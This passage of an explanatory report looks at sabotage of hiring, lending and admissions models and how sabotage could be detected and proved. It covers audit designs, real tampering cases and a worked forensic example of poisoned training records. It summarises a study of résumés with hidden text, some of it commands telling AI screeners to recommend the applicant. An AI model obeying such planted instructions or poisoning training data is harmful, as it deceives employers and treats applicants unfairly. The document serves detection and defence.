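| US Uniform Guidelines on hiring | Documents | Model and training data |
| US credit reporting and equal credit laws | Documents | – |
| EU AI Act, EU and UK data protection laws | Documents | Model and training data |

The Uniform Guidelines are the only US hiring rules in the survey that can give outsiders access to the model and its training data, and the EEOC plans to rescind them. If it does, rejected applicants in the United States would depend even more on lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to hand over code and data. For banks' internal models, the federal guidance of April 2026 requires only a review by the bank itself. The survey has no separate category for university admissions.

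### Registering the search in advance

A useful plan would state which types of model and settings the firm will try, how it will divide the data, and how it will choose the final model. Chou and colleagues point to drug trials, where companies already have to register their statistical analyses in advance. They consider this cheap and simple for a one-time analysis, such as an expert's model in a court case. Registration suits lenders less well, because they keep updating their models and may change what the models should predict.

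The operator also has to register the plan before seeing any results. Otherwise, the operator could train a hundred models in private, find one that rejects a personal enemy, and then register the plan that produced it. A registry could prevent this by choosing the random seeds and splitting the data after the operator has filed the plan.

Chou and colleagues also suggest using public, ready-made models with fewer settings to adjust, which leaves less room for a self-serving choice. They mention tabular foundation models, the kind Alparslan tested. A lender that followed this advice would reduce that risk but would have to guard its table of past cases closely, because a single false row can reverse a decision.

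### Sealing a model without revealing it

Firms often refuse to disclose a model because it is a trade secret. Cryptography offers a partial way around this. A commitment is a seal that fixes a model at a certain date without revealing it. For a simple scorecard, a lender could seal each entry separately. To seal a number of points m, it picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ · hʳ mod p,

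where g, h and the large prime number p are public, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Because r is random, C doesn't give away m. And as long as the lender doesn't know how g and h are related, it can't find a different number of points that would fit the same seal.

Multiplying these seals adds up the numbers inside them. The refused applicant in the earlier example of a three-factor scorecard should have had 498 points, but the altered model gave her 470. If the lender had sealed the original scorecard beforehand, she could multiply the three seals that match her record and ask the lender for R, the sum of the three random numbers. Then she would check whether

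C₁ · C₂ · C₃ = g⁴⁷⁰ · hᴿ mod p.

The sealed points add up to 498, so the lender could not find a value of R that satisfies the equation. If the lender had reported the true total of 498, the equation would have held, and she would still not have learned how many points each factor was worth.

Zero-knowledge proofs extend this idea to almost any calculation, including models with thousands of leaves. They show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else. A lender could prove that its sealed model gave an applicant fewer than 480 points without revealing the exact score. It could also prove that it produced the sealed model by running its stated training code on a sealed dataset. This would expose a direct edit to the model without disclosing the data. But Chou and colleagues note that the developer still supplies the data, so such a proof doesn't show that the data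 are sound.

### Seal first, then test

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that a certificate earned on test data known beforehand need not hold in actual use, and that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this problem. Their remedy depends on the order of events:

1. The lender seals its finished model and gives the seal to the auditor.
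2. The auditor draws new cases at random from the population the model will serve and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender runs the sealed model on these cases and proves, without revealing the model, that its error rate is within the limit.
4. The auditor checks the proof and certifies the seal. From then on, the lender can prove to each applicant that the certified model made the decision.

By the time the lender sees the test cases, it can no longer fit the model to them. The result therefore says something about applicants in general, within a margin of error. If the auditor draws n cases, the chance that the error rate in the sample differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most

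2e^(−2nδ²).

Suppose the lender promises an error rate of at most 20 percent, and the auditor sets δ at 2 percentage points and draws 10,000 cases. The auditor passes the model if it gets at most 22 percent of them wrong. A model with a true error rate of at most 20 percent will fail less than one time in 1,000, and one with a true error rate above 24 percent will pass less than one time in 1,000. A model between those rates may pass or fail. The table shows how the certificate weakens with fewer cases, at the same level of confidence.

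| New cases | Margin δ | Highest true error rate the certificate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 point | 22% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 24% |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 32% |

The main difficulty is that the auditor needs new test cases for each audit, because the lender learns the old ones during the previous audit. Luck and colleagues suggest three solutions: collecting new data regularly, using additional cryptography to hide the test cases from the lender, or continuously auditing real applications. Using more test cases also makes the proof take more computing. In lending, the auditor has to wait until the new loans have either failed or been repaid, and never learns the outcome for people who were refused. A test of selection rates avoids this delay, because it needs only applications and the applicants' groups. New York's hiring audits test selection rates, but they can use past data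 that the vendor itself collected, which is neither new nor independent.

Small groups are a problem here too. If a group makes up 1 percent of applicants, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of its members, and the margin of error for their selection rate is nearly 20 points. To certify fairness toward that group, an auditor has to seek out many more of its members.

The certificate covers only the property the auditor tested, for people like those in the sample. If the economy changes, the certified error rates may no longer hold, even though the model is the same. An updated model needs a new seal and a new test. The auditor also has to be honest, since leaking the test cases in advance would make the result worthless.

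The certificate also doesn't establish that the training data were genuine. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal key, so that a firm couldn't secretly duplicate records, but they leave an efficient version to future work. Even in a record signed by the borrower, the recorded outcome could be false.

A model edited or chosen to refuse one person would almost certainly still pass the audit. But the seal prevents the operator from swapping in such a model after the audit, or from replacing it with a clean one once the victim complains.

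## Has it happened, and how could sabotage be proved?

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which somebody secretly altered a hiring, lending or admissions model to make its scores unfair. The closest cases in lending involve people altering the records that a scoring model reads.

In late 2016, investigators at TD Bank noticed an unusual number of fraudulent car loans from one luxury dealership near Atlanta. When they compared the borrowers' credit reports with older ones, they often found that the scores had jumped drastically. TransUnion, the credit bureau that supplied the reports, traced all the changes to one employee, who had recorded no reasons for them (Norder, 2021, *Georgian implicated in scheme to change credit scores*). Prosecutors allege in the charges that the employee took more than $22,000 to improve the files of about 80 people. The U.S. Department of Justice's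 *Two Men From North Carolina and Georgia Charged With Scheme* puts the alleged payments at $40,000.

Two other schemes ended in prison sentences. In New York, a group deleted or changed more than 4,400 genuine debts in the credit files of hundreds of people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In Alabama, a credit union manager who had stolen from her employer also approved 170 car loans knowing that the applicants' credit scores were false. The scores were off by at least 100 points in 71 cases, according to CU Times (2018).

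All these schemes helped people borrow, and they were easier to discover because some of the borrowers didn't repay. A wrongful refusal leaves the lender with no bad loan to investigate. The Software Engineering Institute (2012) found that most of the insider frauds it studied were discovered through an audit, customer complaints or co-workers' suspicions. Refused applicants seldom know enough to complain, and an audit of group totals would miss an edit aimed at a few of them.

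The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. If there had been 20 cases, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, that chance would be about one in a million.

### The rigged lottery

The best-documented sabotage of a certified decision program comes from US lotteries. Eddie Tipton, a security expert at the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote the software that drew the winning numbers for several games. A Hot Lotto ticket bought in Des Moines, Iowa, in December 2010 won $16.5 million, but nobody claimed the prize for almost a year. Then a Canadian man gave the lottery the ticket's security number but misdescribed the purchase, and lawyers for a trust in Belize tried to collect the money without naming the buyer. The lottery refused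 to pay. In October 2014, investigators released a video of the purchase, and within a week an employee of the Maine lottery identified the buyer as Tipton.

By then the two computers that could have made the draw had been out of service for some time, and their disks were blank. *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, the court opinion on FindLaw, describes the remaining circumstantial evidence. Tipton knew how to install software that alters a computer and then deletes itself. He had also worked on the draw computers about five weeks before the draw, on a day when the security camera recorded only about one second of every minute.

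A jury convicted Tipton in 2015. Two years later the Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge because the state had brought it too late, and ordered a new trial on the ticket charge because of an improper jury instruction. Radio Iowa reported that the new trial never took place because Tipton had pleaded guilty to rigging jackpots in five states. He later sued Iowa, claiming that the state had pressured him into the plea.

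The technical proof came from Wisconsin, where the lottery had kept its old machines in storage without wiping them. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), a consultant found that one file on the machines differed from the version that outside experts had certified. The altered file replaced the random numbers with numbers an insider could calculate in advance, but only for draws after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. Because the date triggered this backdoor, a test on any other day would have found nothing.

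Four past draws met these conditions. When the consultant recreated them on the original machines, he got the exact winning numbers. The game has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so a generator that hadn't been tampered with would repeat a given result only about one time in 14 million.

Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had won one of the four jackpots with numbers he picked by hand. He told investigators that Tipton had given him the numbers on index cards and taken half the money. Rhodes also said Tipton had told him that the altered file had the same size and checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) as the certified one. If so, the certifiers relied on a weak check, because modern cryptographic fingerprints make such a match practically impossible.

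No single piece of this evidence would have proved sabotage. An innocent update can change a file, a jackpot win can be luck, and Tipton's job gave him access to the machines. But it is unlikely that an ordinary bug would make draws predictable on three specific days a year, or that a friend would have the winning numbers beforehand by luck. Investigators could detect the altered file only because Wisconsin had kept both the machines and a certified copy to compare them with.

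### An intern and 2,030 résumés

In China, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern maliciously tampered with code in an internal AI model training project in June and July 2024. The company says the intern acted out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, and that the damage was limited to a research project (TechNode, 2024). So far, these are only allegations, and ByteDance has not accused the intern of making a model unfair to anyone.

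ByteDance dismissed the intern in August but confirmed the dismissal only in October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media, as Fortune (2024) reported. A bank that discovered similar sabotage would have even more reason to keep quiet, since refused applicants might sue.

Job applicants also try to influence screening software from outside. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. They flagged 2,030, about 1 percent, for text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page.

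More than 90 percent of the flagged résumés hid only extra skills, experience or other qualifications, although news reports described the hidden text as instructions to AI. By the study's percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command such as an order to recommend the applicant. Hidden text is older than AI screening. In one of the study's two datasets, between 0.6 and 0.8 percent of résumés already contained it from 2019 to 2023. That share rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025.

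The researchers' program searched for hidden text by looking for letters that were tiny or nearly the same color as the page, then used a language model to check whether the text looked like deliberate manipulation. Manual checks suggested that about 86 percent of the flagged résumés were genuine cases. The researchers consider 1 percent a conservative minimum because the program may have missed some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, but that sample is too small to rule out many misses. If 2 percent of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 13 percent of the time.

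Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which such text improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. Hidden text also does not prove that the applicant meant to cheat. In *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that one of the researchers acknowledged that some people may have used a template without knowing what it contained.

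### Five explanations for an unfair result

An investigator who finds that a model treats a group unfairly has at least five explanations to consider. The table shows the evidence you would typically find for each.

| Explanation | Approved and running versions | Retraining | Access logs | Timing | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Differ, if it came after approval | Unfairness shrinks without the false records or the edit | A change nobody can justify | Starts with that change | Somebody who knew in advance |
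| Inherited bias | Match | Unfairness remains | Nothing unusual | Goes back years | The group that past decisions favored |
| Software fault | May differ | Unfairness ends once somebody fixes the fault | A routine release or import | Starts with that release | Nobody in particular |
| Drift | Match | Unfairness shrinks with newer records | Nothing unusual | Grows gradually | Nobody in particular |
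| Ordinary multiplicity | Match | Results vary with the random seed | Routine retraining | Starts with a new model | Nobody in particular |

Tampering and software faults are easy to confuse, because either can begin overnight and disappear after a repair. A self-serving choice of model looks almost exactly like ordinary multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models refuse different people. To tell those two apart, an investigator needs a record of the models the operator trained and rejected, or evidence that the operator knew whom the chosen model would refuse.

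### A lender whose refusals rise

Suppose a lender gets applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men each month. In February its model refuses 40 percent of each group. The lender updates the model on March 1, and that month it refuses 48 percent of women and 40 percent of men. The impact ratio is 52/60, or 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. But chance alone would change the women's rate this much about one time in 3,000.

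The investigators start by running the March applications through the February model, which refuses 41 percent of the women. They can then divide the increase into two parts:

48 − 40 = (41 − 40) + (48 − 41).

The change in who applied explains only one point of the increase, and the change in the model explains seven. Bias in the old loan files doesn't explain the increase, since the February model was trained on the same files and treated the two groups alike.

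Next they look for a fault or an edit. The applications match the records the model received, and the training code hasn't changed since February. When they rebuild the new model from its code and data, they get an identical copy, so nobody edited it after training.

To test for ordinary multiplicity, they retrain the model 199 times with different random seeds and count how many of these models, k, refuse at least as many women as the live one. If the lender picked its seed blindly, the chance of a result at least this harsh is about

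(1 + k) / 200.

Of the 199 models, 80 are at least as harsh as the live model, so the live model is typical of what these data produce, and the cause must be in the data. If none were as harsh (k = 0), the chance would be one in 200, and the investigators would ask who chose the seed and why.

The training file has grown by 900 loans since February, and 300 of the new records list one outside supplier as their source. When the model is retrained without those 300 records, it refuses 42 percent of the women instead of 48 percent. Most of the 300 records describe women who defaulted, and the banks that supposedly made the loans have no record of 240 of the loans.

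This shows that the records are false, but somebody could have loaded test data by mistake. The access log shows that an analyst's account uploaded the 300 records late one night, two days before the training run, and the supplier says it never sent them. The analyst's brother owns a loan brokerage that gained customers in March. That alone is weak evidence, because any rise in refusals benefits some competitor. But in February, before the update, the brokerage had ordered advertisements aimed at women whom this lender had turned down. The brother, like Rhodes with his index cards, seems to have known the result in advance.

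The analyst could still argue that somebody else used the account, so the investigators would need evidence of who was using it at the time. Their case that tampering occurred is much stronger than their case that this analyst did it. If the lender had deleted the February model and the upload log, the investigators might not have been able to prove even the tampering.

### Discrimination without intent

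A rejected applicant may not have to prove any of this. US employment law prohibits some practices that exclude a protected group even when no one intended them to. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department until 1965, and then required a high school diploma or certain test scores for better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work. The Court held that good intentions did not make such requirements lawful.

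Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. Applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can win if they identify another practice that would serve the employer as well with less unequal effects and the employer refuses to adopt it.

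If someone sabotaged an employer's model, the employer would have trouble with the second step, because the planted part of the score has nothing to do with the job. The applicants would not need to know who planted it. But the rule protects groups, so it would not help a person singled out by a personal enemy for reasons unrelated to a protected trait.

Federal agencies are giving up enforcement of the disparate impact rule. The Justice Department, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had all moved against it by late 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission did so in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). The commission argued that disparate impact cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance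 on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The commission's objection has some merit, since an employer that fears a lawsuit could adjust its decisions by race to make the totals equal. But an employer can defend unequal totals by showing that its test predicts job performance.

Only Congress can change Title VII, and the agencies' views don't bind the courts, so applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins, and those records would be most of the evidence in a sabotage case.

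### What the EU AI Act requires

European law also prohibits unequal effects, which it calls indirect discrimination, without requiring proof of intent. The EU's AI Act adds technical duties for high-risk systems, which include most of those that screen job applicants, decide on university admissions or assess people's creditworthiness.

Such systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime. Both the provider, usually the vendor, and the organization that uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That is short for a sabotage investigation; in the Iowa lottery case, nearly four years passed between the draw and the tip that identified Tipton. The Act also doesn't list which events a hiring or lending system must log, so a vendor might record every score without recording who changed the training data.

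The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their results. An employee with legitimate access, such as Tipton, does not clearly fit that description. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, and inputs designed to make the model fail. The duty to guard against data poisoning is not limited to attacks by third parties.

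These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for hiring, lending and admissions systems.

### When the vendor was the target

A US employer that uses a vendor's sabotaged model can be liable under Title VII for the model's unequal effects, even if the employer knew nothing about the attack. The employer could try to recover its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract and whether the vendor was careless.

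Applicants may also be able to sue the vendor directly. In 2024, the judge in the Workday case allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a vendor screening applicants acts as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The saboteur could face criminal charges, as Tipton did under Wisconsin's computer crime law.

In lending, a saboteur may target a credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. If an insider damaged someone's file, that person could sue the bureau, but would generally have to show that its procedures were inadequate, not just that the file was wrong.

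The AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. The vendor has to secure the system, while the employer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Rejected applicants don't receive the fines. They also can't claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, because those rules exclude discrimination and purely financial losses. Applicants would have to rely on national discrimination law or on data protection law, which allows claims for damage from unlawful processing of personal data.
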